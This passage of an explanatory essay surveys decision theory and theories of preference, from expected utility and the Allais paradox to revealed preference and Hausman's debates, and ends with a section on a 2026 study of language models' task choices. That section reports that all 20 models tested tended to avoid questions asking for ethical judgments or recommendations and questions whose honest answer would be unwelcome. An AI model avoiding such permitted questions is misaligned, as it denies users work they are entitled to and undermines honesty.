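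The utilities 1, 2 and 3 represent Ana's ranking of juice, coffee and tea, and so do 1, 2 and 100, but neither set represents her preferences once lotteries are included. She is indifferent between coffee and a lottery with a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of juice, so the two should have the same expected utility. Coffee has a utility of 2 in both sets, but the lottery's expected utility is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4 with the first set and 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 1 = 70.3 with the second.

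We can choose only the zero and the unit of the scale freely. Suppose another function v also represents her preferences over lotteries, with v(juice) = b and v(tea) = a + b, where a is positive. She is indifferent between any outcome X and a lottery with chance u(X) of tea and 1 − u(X) of juice, so v(X) = u(X)(a + b) + (1 − u(X))b = a·u(X) + b. If v assigns 10 to juice and 30 to tea, it must assign 24 to coffee. Squaring the original numbers would preserve the order of the drinks, but coffee would get 0.49 while the lottery with a 0.7 chance of tea would still get 0.7, even though she is indifferent between them.

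A scale that can be shifted and rescaled in this way is an interval scale, like Celsius or Fahrenheit. These changes alter the utilities but not the ratios between differences in utility. For Ana, the step from juice to coffee is 7/3 times the step from coffee to tea on every permitted scale. But we can't say that she likes tea twice as much as coffee, because the zero is arbitrary. We also can't compare her utilities with Ben's. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, two people rank all lotteries over three holidays the same way, even though the holidays range from living hell to a dream come true for one person and only from bad to quite bad for the other.

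It is also unclear how far the 0.7 measures strength of preference. Ana may demand a high chance of tea because she likes coffee nearly as much, or because she likes coffee much less but dislikes taking chances. The standard theory does not separate these two explanations.

Some people reject continuity when an outcome is terrible. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Arlo, who prefers $100 to $10, and $10 to slow, fatal torture. Continuity implies that some lottery between $100 and the torture is worth at least $10 to him, but refusing every such lottery does not look irrational. Defenders reply that people accept a tiny risk of death when they cross the road to pick up a $10 bill. This shows that most people make such trades, but not that everyone must.

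### Independence and the Allais choices

The usual argument for independence is that a prize two lotteries share gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Suppose two lotteries depend on the same coin toss and pay the same on tails, but the first pays a better prize on heads. Someone who takes the first does better on heads and no worse on tails.

The French economist Maurice Allais described choices in the early 1950s that break the axiom. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of 100 numbered tickets determines the prize:

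| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L₂ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L₃ | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L₄ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L₂ to L₁, because they would rather have $2,400 for certain than risk ending up with nothing. They also prefer L₃ to L₄, because they will probably get nothing either way and the bigger prize seems worth one extra losing ticket. But L₁ and L₂ pay the same on tickets 35 to 100, and so do L₃ and L₄. On the other tickets, L₁ is identical to L₃, and L₂ to L₄, so by independence anyone who prefers L₂ to L₁ must prefer L₄ to L₃.

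No utility function can represent both preferences. If L₂ has a higher expected utility than L₁, then subtracting the shared 0.66 × u($2,400) from both sides leaves

0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0).

If L₃ has a higher expected utility than L₄, subtracting the shared 0.66 × u($0) leaves the same inequality the other way round.

Allais meant this as an argument about what a rational person may prefer, but from the late 1970s onwards decision theorists used it as experimental evidence against expected utility theory (Mongin, 2019). Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, re-analysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the effect fragile. It tends to appear when the stakes are high but hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one (as $2,400 is to $2,500), and when the experimenter states each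 lottery as a simple list of chances. It tends to reverse when the risky lotteries split the probability equally between the lowest and highest prizes.

Fragility matters for predicting choices, but much less for Allais's argument, which requires only one reasonable person with these preferences. Defenders of independence can reply that such a person has misdescribed the outcomes. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 involves regret, so it is a worse outcome than winning nothing in L₃. With the regret included, L₁ and L₃ no longer match, and the conflict with independence disappears. But as with the stamp collector's redescribed outcomes, something must limit which differences count.

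The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed in 2013 to keep the outcomes as they are and weaken independence. Her formula starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Suppose instead that utility equals dollars and r(p) = p^1.2, which gives uncertain improvements less weight than their probability. L₁ then scores about 2,398 and L₂ 2,400, while L₃ scores about 661 and L₄ about 658, so the formula yields both Allais preferences. To accept this theory, one must accept that a prize shared by two lotteries can affect which one is preferred.

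### Acts and the beliefs behind them

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have stated probabilities, which most decisions lack. A mountaineer considering a summit attempt may have weather statistics, but she still has to judge whether they apply to that day. Leonard Savage addressed this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) by deriving both probabilities and utilities from preferences.

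Savage begins with states of the world, which the person cannot control, and outcomes, which she cares about. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. Going for a stroll without an umbrella, for example, assigns a comfortable stroll to "dry" and a miserable one to "rain". The value of an act f is

U(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s, P(s) is the probability the person gives to s, and f(s) is the outcome of the act in that state. Suppose a stroll without an umbrella has utility 10 if it is dry and 0 if it rains, and a stroll with one has utility 6 in both. If Ana thinks the chance of rain is 0.3, the acts score 7 and 6, so she leaves the umbrella at home. Above a 0.4 chance of rain she takes it.

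Her choices among bets reveal her probability of rain. If she would rather have £10 if it stays dry than £10 if it rains, she presumably thinks dry weather is more likely. To measure the probability, we can offer her a choice between "£10 if it rains" and "£10 if one of the first n tickets is drawn" from 100 equally likely tickets. If she is indifferent at n = 30, her probability of rain is 0.3. Savage proved that when a person's preferences over acts satisfy his axioms, exactly one probability function represents her beliefs, and her utility function is fixed except for its zero and unit.

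The bets reveal beliefs only if the weather does not change what £10 is worth to her. Savage therefore assumed that the value of an outcome does not depend on the state in which it occurs. He also assumed the sure-thing principle, a version of independence. Under this principle, if two acts have the same outcome in some states, their ranking depends only on the other states. The Allais choices violate this principle too.

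The first of these assumptions causes trouble with Savage's acts. Suppose Ana is buying either cocoa or lemonade for the weekend and likes lemonade more in hot weather than in cold. "Drinking lemonade" is then worth more in one state than in the other, so the outcome has to be "drinking lemonade in hot weather". But Savage's theorem requires her to rank every function from states to outcomes, including one that assigns "drinking lemonade in hot weather" to the state in which the weather is cold. With two drinks and two kinds of weather, there are four such outcomes and 16 functions, 12 of which are impossible in this way. More detailed outcomes make the assumption about value more plausible but increase the number of impossible acts. It is hard to see what a preference between two impossible acts would be, though some philosophers consider such acts a harmless fiction.

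Savage's formula also gives each state one probability, whatever the person does. Suppose a smoker divides the future into a long life and a short one:

| Act | Long life | Short life |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 11 | 1 |
| Quit | 10 | 0 |

Smoking scores one point more whatever the probability of a long life, because the table ignores the effect of smoking on how long the smoker lives. Savage could replace the states with facts about how the smoker's body would react to tobacco, which his decision does not affect. But to choose suitable states, the theorist must already know which ones the smoker considers independent of his acts, even though the theory is supposed to derive his beliefs rather than assume them.

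### Propositions

Richard Jeffrey avoided both problems in 1965 by using propositions for everything. "It rains", "Ana takes an umbrella" and "the smoker lives to 90" are all propositions, which philosophers often treat as sets of possible worlds. An act is simply a proposition that the person can make true. The desirability of a proposition p is

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p),

where the pᵢ are mutually exclusive ways for p to be true that together cover all the possibilities, and P(pᵢ | p) is the probability of pᵢ given p.

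Suppose the smoker's chance of a long life is 0.5 if he smokes and 0.8 if he quits. If the utilities in the table are used as desirabilities, the desirability of smoking is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 1 = 6, and that of quitting is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. He should therefore quit, and this calculation does not require states that are independent of his choice.

However, conditional probabilities do not distinguish causes from correlations. If smoking were harmless, but a gene caused both the urge to smoke and an early death, quitting could still rank above smoking on the same numbers, although quitting would not lengthen the smoker's life. Philosophers developed causal decision theory to deal with such cases.

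Jeffrey's ranking also includes events that nobody chooses. Suppose Ana has planned a picnic. If it rains, the picnic is equally likely to go ahead in the wet or to be cancelled by her friends, and these outcomes have desirabilities of −2.5 and −1.5. "It rains" has a desirability of 0.5 × (−2.5) + 0.5 × (−1.5) = −2, and she can rank it against "it stays dry" or against an act. In Savage's theory, rain is a state, and Ana ranks only acts. Jeffrey also leaves out any proposition to which the person gives zero probability, so Ana never has to rank drinking lemonade in hot weather when she is certain it is cold.

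The price is that preferences no longer determine beliefs. Suppose Ana thinks rain has a probability of 0.6, and that dry weather has a desirability of 3. Now multiply the probability of every proposition by 1 + D/3, where D is its desirability, and divide its desirability by the same factor:

| Proposition | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | 0.6 | −2 | 0.2 | −6 |
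| It stays dry | 0.4 | 3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| One or the other | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Probability times desirability is the same before and after, so Jeffrey's formula still holds. The order of the propositions is also unchanged, as long as nothing in Ana's ranking had a desirability of −3 or lower. Her preferences therefore fit both sets of numbers equally well, though rain is more likely in one set and dry weather in the other.

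The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theorem behind Jeffrey's theory in the 1960s. It assumes that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that when p and q exclude each other, "p or q" never ranks above both or below both. A further axiom, impartiality, concerns a test for equal probability. Suppose a person is indifferent between p and q, and prefers r to either. If she is also indifferent between "p or r" and "q or r", she must think p and q equally likely, since otherwise one of the combinations would give her a better chance of r. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result whichever r is used. Jeffrey began his defence of the axiom by saying that it is there "because we need it".

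Economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory, perhaps because many of them want to derive beliefs from preferences alone. The philosopher James Joyce thinks preferences are not enough for this, and proposes adding axioms about which propositions a person considers more likely. Richard Bradley showed in 1998 that ranking conditional propositions, such as "if it rains, the picnic goes ahead", also yields a single probability function.

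### A dog rather than a cat

Two propositions can both be true, so some comparisons between them are ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three readings of a preference for having a dog over having a cat. Someone may mean that she prefers having only a dog to having only a cat. If she already has a cat, she may mean that she prefers having both to having just the cat. If she already has a dog, she may mean that she prefers having just the dog to having both.

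The logicians Sören Halldén (1957) and Georg Henrik von Wright (1963) adopted the first reading as a general rule, now known as conjunctive expansion:

p ≻ q if and only if (p and not q) ≻ (q and not p).

Von Wright explained the rule in terms of changes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) recounts. Applied to the pets, his account gives four cases:

| What she has now | What she would rather do |
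|---|---|
| Both | give up the cat than give up the dog |
| Only a dog | keep it than swap it for a cat |
| Only a cat | swap it for a dog than keep it |
| Neither | get a dog than get a cat |

The rule always treats a preference between a dog and a cat as a comparison between having only a dog and having only a cat. It fails when one alternative includes the other. Someone can prefer a spaniel to a dog of unknown breed, but the rule would require them to consider "a spaniel and not a dog", which is impossible.

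Conjunctive expansion can also conflict with Jeffrey's formula. Suppose that for Ana, having only a dog has a desirability of 10, having only a cat 6, and having both 0, because they fight. By von Wright's rule, she prefers a dog to a cat. But suppose also that she has a 0.5 chance of having a cat if she has a dog, and a 0.1 chance of having a dog if she has a cat. By Jeffrey's formula, "Ana has a dog" then has a desirability of 5 and "Ana has a cat" has 5.4, so the ranking is reversed. Both rankings are correct, because von Wright's rule compares having each pet without the other, while Jeffrey's formula takes account of what else is likely to be true.

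### Other things equal

A preference between two propositions leaves the rest of the world unspecified. Sven Ove Hansson recalls telling his wife that a round table is better than a square one for their living room. He meant that a round table would be better than a square one of similar height, wood, finish and price, not that any round table would be better than any square one. Philosophers call this a ceteris paribus preference, from the Latin for "other things equal".

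Von Wright built this condition into a principle he called amplification. If p ≻ q, then for any separate matter r, the person prefers "p and r" to "q and r", and "p and not r" to "q and not r". Someone who prefers red wine to white must therefore prefer red whether both are poisoned or neither is. Amplification implies no preference between poisoned red and safe white, because they differ in more than colour.

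The principle is still very demanding. A person who generally prefers red wine, but not with fish, violates it when r is "fish is on the table". One response is to read the condition as "other things normal", so that her preference holds at ordinary dinners. This is closer to how people talk, but someone then has to decide which dinners are normal. Another response is to state what the preference depends on.

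Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004), in *CP-nets*, took the second course. Their conditional preference network, or CP-net, is a diagram with one node for each feature of an outcome. An arrow from one feature to another means that preferences about the second depend on the first, and a table at each node lists the preferences in each case. Their simplest example has two features, soup and wine, with an arrow from soup to wine:

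| Feature | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | none | fish ≻ vegetable |
| Wine | fish soup | white ≻ red |
| Wine | vegetable soup | red ≻ white |

Each line holds with everything else equal. The second line puts fish soup with white wine above fish soup with red. The first, with red wine in both meals, puts fish soup with red above vegetable soup with red. The third puts vegetable soup with red above vegetable soup with white. By transitivity, these three comparisons rank all four meals:

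fish and white ≻ fish and red ≻ vegetable and red ≻ vegetable and white.

The diner therefore prefers the right soup with the wrong wine to the wrong soup with the right wine, though nobody asked her about that trade-off directly. In general, a wrong choice on one feature is worse than a wrong choice on a feature that depends on it. The first line does not hold for a diner who minds a bad match more than a dull soup, because with red wine she would rather have the vegetable soup.

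CP-nets greatly reduce the number of questions an evaluator must answer. Ten features with two options each make 1,024 outcomes, but if each feature after the first depends only on the one before it, a CP-net needs only 19 statements of preference. One finds the best outcome by choosing the preferred option for each feature that depends on no others, then for the features that depend on those, and so on.

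If the arrows contain no loop, at least one complete and transitive ranking fits all the tables, but if they do, there may be none. Suppose someone prefers a bag that matches whichever shoes she is wearing, but prefers shoes that contrast with whichever bag she is carrying. Starting with black shoes and a black bag, she would rather switch to brown shoes, then to a brown bag, then back to black shoes, and then back to a black bag, which returns her to where she started.

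Even a CP-net without loops may leave outcomes unranked. If a diner prefers meat to fish and red wine to white, and neither preference depends on the other, the network does not rank meat with white wine against fish with red. Boutilier and colleagues add a main course to the soup example, which gives eight meals and 28 pairs. The network ranks all but one pair. The diner may well prefer one of those two meals, but the tables do not contain enough information to show which.

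## Choices, mental states and what a preference is

A diner can fill in the tables of a CP-net by answering questions about her tastes. Many economists would rather infer an ordering from the meals she chooses, which is possible only if her choices are consistent in certain ways. Even then, philosophers and economists disagree about whether the ordering is her preference or just a summary of her choices.

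### From choices to an ordering

A choice function gives, for every menu, the alternative or alternatives that a person chooses from it. Suppose Ana has faced every menu containing at least two of tea, coffee and juice. The middle column records her choices, and the last column changes one of them:

| Menu | Ana's choice | With one entry changed |
|---|---|---|
| tea, coffee | tea | tea |
| coffee, juice | coffee | coffee |
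| tea, juice | tea | **juice** |
| tea, coffee, juice | tea | tea |

The middle column fits an ordering with tea above coffee and coffee above juice, because Ana always takes the highest-ranked drink on the menu. No ordering fits the last column, because her choices from pairs put tea above coffee, coffee above juice and juice above tea. She also takes tea when all three drinks are available, but switches to juice when the café runs out of coffee, even though she wouldn't have ordered coffee.

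That switch violates contraction consistency, which Amartya Sen called property α. It requires that a person who chooses A from a menu also choose A from any smaller menu that still contains it. For someone who always chooses exactly one alternative, α is enough to recover an ordering. Let A ≻ B mean that she chooses A from {A, B}, and suppose that A ≻ B and B ≻ C. She cannot choose B from {A, B, C}, because by α she would then choose B from {A, B}. She cannot choose C either, because she would then choose C from {B, C}. So she chooses A, and by α she also chooses A from {A, C}, which makes the relation transitive. α also implies that she chooses her pick from a larger menu over each other alternative on that menu when the two are paired, so her pick is the top-ranked alternative on the menu.

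Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, point out that when α fails, the order of a person's choices matters. With the changed entry, Ana takes tea if a waiter offers all three drinks at once. If the waiter offers coffee first and she declines, she then chooses between tea and juice, and takes juice.

Some changes to the table only produce a different ordering. If Ana had taken juice over coffee and left the other entries alone, her ranking would be tea, juice, coffee. With three drinks there are 24 ways to fill in the table, and six of them fit an ordering, so someone choosing at random would fit one a quarter of the time. With four drinks the chance falls to one in 864. A full table of consistent choices is therefore good evidence that something systematic produced them, but it doesn't show what that was.

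If a person may choose several alternatives from one menu, an ordering also requires property β: if she chooses both A and B from a menu, she chooses both or neither from any menu that adds alternatives to it. Sen illustrated the two properties with sport. Property α implies that a world champion from Pakistan is also a champion of Pakistan. Property β implies that if several players share the Pakistani title and one of them is a world champion, all of them are world champions.

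Gaps in a ranking lead to violations of β. Ana, who cannot rank teaching against translating, would take either job. If the menu also includes the better-paid teaching post, she would no longer take the original teaching job but might still translate. Her choices satisfy α, because removing an alternative never makes a maximal one worse than another that remains. They violate β, because she would take either original job from the short menu but only the translating job, of those two, from the longer one.

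The weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) combines the two properties. If two menus both contain A and B, and a person chooses A from the first and B from the second, WARP requires her to also choose A from the second. A choice function that covers every menu comes from a weak ordering exactly when it satisfies WARP. For someone who always chooses a single alternative, WARP is equivalent to α. People sometimes violate both conditions for good reasons, but even when they never do, there is still a question of what the ordering represents.

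Paul Samuelson introduced a version of WARP in 1938 for shoppers, whose menus are the bundles they can afford. Observers see real shoppers choose from only a few menus, which can hide a cycle. If someone records only Ana's choices from the three pairs in the last column, no two menus share two drinks, so her choices satisfy WARP despite forming a cycle. Hendrik Houthakker solved this problem in 1950 with a stronger axiom that rules out cycles of any length. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) explains that economists now use such functions to predict choices from menus they have not observed.

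### Preference as a pattern of choice

Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, define behaviourism as the view that preferences and other mental states in social science are only redescriptions of what people do. Mentalism, the opposing view, holds that these states are real phenomena that, like electrons in physics, nobody observes directly. Beck distinguishes behaviourism from two other positions also called "revealed preference theory": using Houthakker's and Afriat's methods, and accepting only choices as evidence. An economist can do either and still think that preferences are states of mind.

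Economists often describe Samuelson as a behaviourist, though some historians doubt that he was one. He introduced the phrase "revealed preference" ten years after his 1938 article, and the word "revealed" suggests that choices are evidence of something else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists did not follow him in defining preferences by choices.

Two later defences are more explicit. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008) that economic models make no assumptions about the brain, so evidence about the brain cannot refute them. For them, saying that someone maximises utility means only that her choices are consistent. Ken Binmore, in *Rational Decisions* (2008), calls it a fallacy to explain a choice by a preference, as when we say that Ana chooses tea because she prefers it. On his account, we say that she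 prefers tea because she chooses it.

Choices alone do not reveal preferences, because they also depend on beliefs, which can be wrong. Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, describes two men with opposite preferences who both have dinner at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but believes that it is closed. An economist could add their beliefs to the model, but to infer those beliefs from behaviour she would first have to know what each man prefers.

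The philosopher Johanna Thoma replies in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) by accepting what she calls a limited mentalism, in which the economist describes the options as the person understands them. Tony believed Vesuvio was not an option, so we can't infer from his dinner how he ranks it. Preference can still be choice, but only choice among the options the person believes she has. Daniel Hausman, the main defender of a mentalist view in economics, objects that Tony and Vincent then no longer make the same choice, and nobody could tell the difference by watching them. This objection is decisive against anyone who wants economics to rest on observed behaviour alone, but it is weaker against Thoma, who has given up that aim.

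People also have preferences between outcomes that they never get to choose between. In a version of a simple game that Rubinstein and Salant use, Ana and Ben each go to the café or the park without knowing where the other will be. Both prefer meeting at the café to meeting at the park, and prefer either to missing each other. Ana's choices can reveal that she would rather go wherever Ben is, but not that she would rather meet at the café than at the park, because she does not control where Ben goes. Yet this second preference is what makes the café the better meeting place for both of them.

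A behaviourist can appeal to what Ana would choose if she could decide for both of them. Hausman answers that a hypothetical choice is only a prediction of a choice. That prediction assumes that she is already disposed to choose the café if she comes to believe that the decision is hers. He considers such a disposition a mental preference. In his own example, people vote because they prefer one candidate to win, though no single voter chooses the winner. Their past votes help predict how they will vote between two new candidates only because they are evidence of which policies and personalities the voters prefer.

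Behaviourism also seems to make explanations circular. If preferring tea is simply choosing it, then "Ana chose tea because she preferred it" means that she chose it because she chose it. Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation can work by bringing many facts under one pattern, without identifying a cause. Ana's choice does not explain itself, but learning that it belongs to an ordering that also covers her choices from 20 other menus is informative. This answers the circularity objection, though economists who want to know what caused the choice will still need a further explanation.

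Choices that fit an ordering perfectly can still mislead an observer about a person's preferences. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who receives the files of two job candidates in alphabetical order and takes A. An observer would conclude that he prefers candidate A, but he has not read the files and likes whichever one is on top. They also imagine someone who, because of a mental fault, always picks whatever will make him least happy. His choices satisfy WARP, but the ordering they reveal is the reverse of his real ranking.

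### Hausman's total comparative evaluations

Hausman set out his own account in the 2012 book *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, and later answered his critics. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, starts from five axioms that he finds in the way economists use preferences. Two of them are completeness and transitivity. The other three are usually left unstated:

- Context independence: a person's ranking of two alternatives does not change from one context to another or depend on what else is on the menu.
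- Stability: her preferences stay largely the same over the period that the economist is studying.
- Choice determination: among the alternatives she knows to be available, she never chooses one when she prefers another.

People violate all five axioms, which Hausman regards as idealisations. Someone choosing from a short list of cars may come fairly close to satisfying them. Hausman argues that whatever preferences are, they must be the kind of thing that could satisfy the axioms.

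Economists assume that preferences determine choices, so they must use total preferences, which rank options by everything the person finds relevant. Suppose Jill would enjoy a concert but visits her uncle because she promised to. In everyday speech, she may say that she would prefer the concert. That ranking by enjoyment is only a partial preference, and it does not determine her choice. Her total preference also takes the promise into account. A total preference can still rest on a whim, since "total" refers to how much the ranking covers, not to how carefully she arrived at it.

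An agent's choices also depend on her beliefs, so Hausman calls her preference ranking subjective, meaning that it ranks alternatives as she understands them. For the ranking to be independent of context, each alternative must then include everything that matters to her, as Arrow recommended. Jack, for example, would have to rank complete states of the world that differ only in the number of scoops of ice cream, rather than just prefer two scoops to one.

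Hausman also uses the account to show how economic explanations of choice can avoid being trivial. If people had preferences only among the options in front of them, economists could explain each choice only by saying that the person preferred it. Economists avoid this by deriving preferences between acts from beliefs about their consequences and preferences between those consequences, as Savage did.

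The argument for total preferences is strong, but it does not show that they have to be mental. Any ranking that works with beliefs to produce choices could satisfy the five axioms, whether it belongs to a person, a committee or a machine.

### Three replies and Hausman's answers

Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, argues that economists do not need an explicit definition of preferences, because the axioms and the way economists use them give the term all the meaning it requires. He denies that preferences in economics are judgments that one thing is better than another. He also objects that Hausman's account commits economists to an implausible psychology, in which people form preferences by weighing all their partial evaluations against one another.

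Hausman says this misreads him, though he admits that some of his wording encouraged it. People would need such a process to form a complete and transitive ranking of everything, but he thinks nobody has such a ranking and economists need no theory of how to form one. By "evaluation" he means only a ranking that influences choice, wherever it comes from. Angner points out that leading post-war economists refused to say anything about what lies behind preferences. Hausman replies that they were mistaken about their own practice, which treats preferences as subjective. He thinks an explicit account is useful because it reminds economists that they have to explain where preferences between acts come from. If an evaluation is only a ranking that influences choice, however, Angner has little left to reject.

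Guala argues that preferences are dispositions, like the solubility of salt, rather than behaviour or mental states. We can know that salt dissolves in water without knowing any chemistry. A preference is a disposition to choose something given certain beliefs, and different mechanisms can produce the same preference. Suppose Tony once got food poisoning from a pepperoni pizza. The next time someone offers him one, he feels sick and refuses. The time after that, he remembers the poisoning and decides against it. By the third time, he refuses out of habit.

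The mechanism behind a preference need not be psychological. A flat-hunter who prefers whichever flat is better on two out of three criteria can have cyclic preferences, and so can a hiring committee that compares candidates by majority vote. The flat-hunter can remove her cycle by weighing the criteria more carefully, but the committee has to change its voting rules. Biologists also find orderly preferences in animals. For example, hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are more reluctant to abandon a good shell than a poor one.

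Functionalist philosophers would call all of these mental states. Dietrich and List hold that a state plays the role of a preference if it motivates an agent's actions, whatever it is made of. Guala replies that using the word "mental" this broadly achieves little, because no single science explains the preferences of people, committees, crabs and robots.

Hausman accepts Guala's main point that committees, animals and robots can have preferences in the sense of belief-dependent dispositions, though the causes of these dispositions differ from those in humans. He also agrees that his own mentalist view covers only human preferences. This is a large concession because it makes the mental character of preference a fact about how humans come to have preferences, not part of what a preference is.

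Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, objects that people rarely have attitudes to alternatives as detailed as context independence requires. Suppose someone drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To fit both choices into one ordering, a theorist must distinguish coffee on a quiet day from coffee before a meeting. Her liking for coffee and her wish to stay calm explain her choices, but neither is the preference in the theorist's model.

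She concludes that economists should treat preferences as descriptions of actual or hypothetical choices and leave the causes of those choices out of the model. People choose from habit, impulse, duty or careful thought, and psychologists disagree about how these work. A theory of consistent choice can cover all these cases, and researchers have also applied it to rats and pigeons.

Hausman replies that choices are no more detailed than attitudes. Observers see only that she drank coffee one day and tea the next, and an economist who has watched her for weeks may still be surprised when a sore throat makes her choose tea on a quiet day. Context independence is an idealisation on either view. He adds that a total preference already leaves out most of the psychology, because it does not distinguish habit, duty and impulse. Beck makes a similar point for functionalism, which also lets economists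 ignore the mechanism as long as something plays the right role.

Thoma gives good reasons for ignoring the causes of choice, but they don't require preferences to be choices. Guala's account of preferences as dispositions also lets us ignore those causes. It deals more easily with Tony's false belief, and with Ana's preference for meeting at the café, since a disposition can exist when nothing triggers it.

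### Language models as a test case

Language models can choose between tasks, but whether they have mental states is disputed. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from ten providers in August 2026. They required each model to name one of two tasks on the first line of its answer and then do that task. In most earlier experiments, researchers only asked models which outcome they preferred. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), for instance, asked about outcomes such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty.

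One experiment gave models a choice between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. Three kinds of task were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and three creative, such as inventing metaphors. Each model faced 900 of these choices. For the same amount of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative.

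In another study, models chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers took 180 questions from the website Quora and added 20 "leisure" questions, derived from what models wrote when free to write about anything. Nearly every model ranked the leisure questions highest. All 20 models tended to avoid questions that asked for ethical judgments or recommendations, and questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

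The remaining experiment used 180 tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. Models favoured scientific and technical work and avoided real estate. The researchers cut off each answer after 300 tokens (short pieces of text), so the models only began the tasks, but they did not know about the cutoff when they chose.

To measure coherence, Wang and colleagues looked at every set of three questions or tasks that a model had compared in pairs, and counted how often its choices formed a cycle. They compared each question only with the questions in the same position in the other nine categories, which gives 2,400 possible triples for each model. The GDPval tasks give another 1,680. A model choosing at random would produce cycles in about a quarter of the triples, because two of the eight possible results for a triple are cycles.

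More capable models had fewer cycles. For the questions, the correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its rate of cycles was −0.67. Some of this pattern comes from position bias, which means picking an option because of where it appears. When two GDPval tasks were otherwise equally attractive, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 257 to 1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second by about 40 to 1. Since the researchers randomised the order, a model that always picks the first option produces cycles about as often as one that chooses at random.

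When Wang and colleagues excluded models with strong position biases, the correlation for the questions weakened only to −0.60, though the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For GDPval, the correlation weakened to −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with 13 models. They still prefer the results for all 20 models because they consider cyclic choices incoherent whatever causes them. But on GDPval, the apparent link between capability and coherence may largely reflect weaker models choosing by position.

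Chance also affects the number of cycles, because the models ran at a setting that makes their answers partly random. Suppose a model has a perfectly transitive ranking but follows it in 60% of choices. Its choices will form a cycle in 24% of triples, nearly as often as random choices would. If it follows the ranking 90% of the time, they will form a cycle in 9%. Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models have stronger preferences, which by itself would reduce the number of cycles. The fall in cycles therefore does not show that weaker models have cyclic preferences.

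The published rankings cannot show whether the models have an ordering, because the method assumes one, so evidence for an ordering has to come from the raw choices. Wang and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a single score and predicts how often it will beat another from the difference between their scores. Such scores cannot form a cycle. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to Ana's choices from pairs in the last column of the drinks table would be the same for all three drinks, as if she were indifferent. No model ever compared the first question in one category with the second in another, so the relative scores of such questions also depend on a statistical penalty that pulls all scores towards zero.

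A behaviourist would say that a model has preferences to the extent that its choices fit an ordering. Wang and colleagues use "preference" in much this way, to mean a disposition to choose, and take no position on whether models have experiences. But even a behaviourist has to decide what the alternatives are. Llama 3.3 70B has almost no detectable ranking of the GDPval tasks, yet it very consistently ranks "first on the list" above "second on the list". Its choices are therefore coherent if the alternatives are list positions, but not if they are tasks. Thoma's approach allows either description, provided that it matches what the model registers about its options.

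On Hausman's account, the results do not show that models have preferences in the sense that humans do, because that requires the right mental capacities. He would allow them preferences in Guala's sense. But total preferences should also guide behaviour beyond the choice at hand. If a person said she loved chocolate but never made any effort to get it, we would doubt that she was expressing a total preference. The evidence on whether models' preferences do this is less favourable. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect.

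Guala would want to know whether a model's choices change systematically as the costs change, as the crabs' choices do. The experiment with short and long tasks comes closest to testing this, because it varies the amount of work. Explaining the dispositions would then be a job for engineers. Wang and colleagues suspect that training objectives do not account for many of them, since developers reward models for doing tedious work. They could not check this, because they had no access to the models from before the later stages of training. On Guala's view, a model can have a preference even if nobody knows its cause. Angner would need to decide only whether the theory predicts what the models choose next, not what their preferences really are.

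## How the menu and the frame enter the ordering

When Llama 3.3 70B favours whichever task comes first, its preference depends on how researchers arranged the menu. Human preferences also depend on presentation and on what else is available, sometimes for good reasons. Economists can add these circumstances to the ordering as context, or redescribe the alternatives so that one ordering covers every case. Without restrictions, either method can fit any set of choices.

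### The last mango

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen indexed a person's preferences by who chooses and from which menu. The notation A ≽ᵢ[j, S] B means that person i ranks A at least as high as B when person j chooses from menu S. The pair (j, S) is an instance of the context index k.

Suppose Ben is a dinner guest who likes mangoes more than apples but thinks it rude to take the last fruit of its kind:

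| Who chooses Ben's fruit | Fruit on the tray | Ben's preference |
|---|---|---|
| The host | one mango, two apples | mango ≻ apple |
| Ben | one mango, two apples | apple ≻ mango |
| Ben | two mangoes, two apples | mango ≻ apple |

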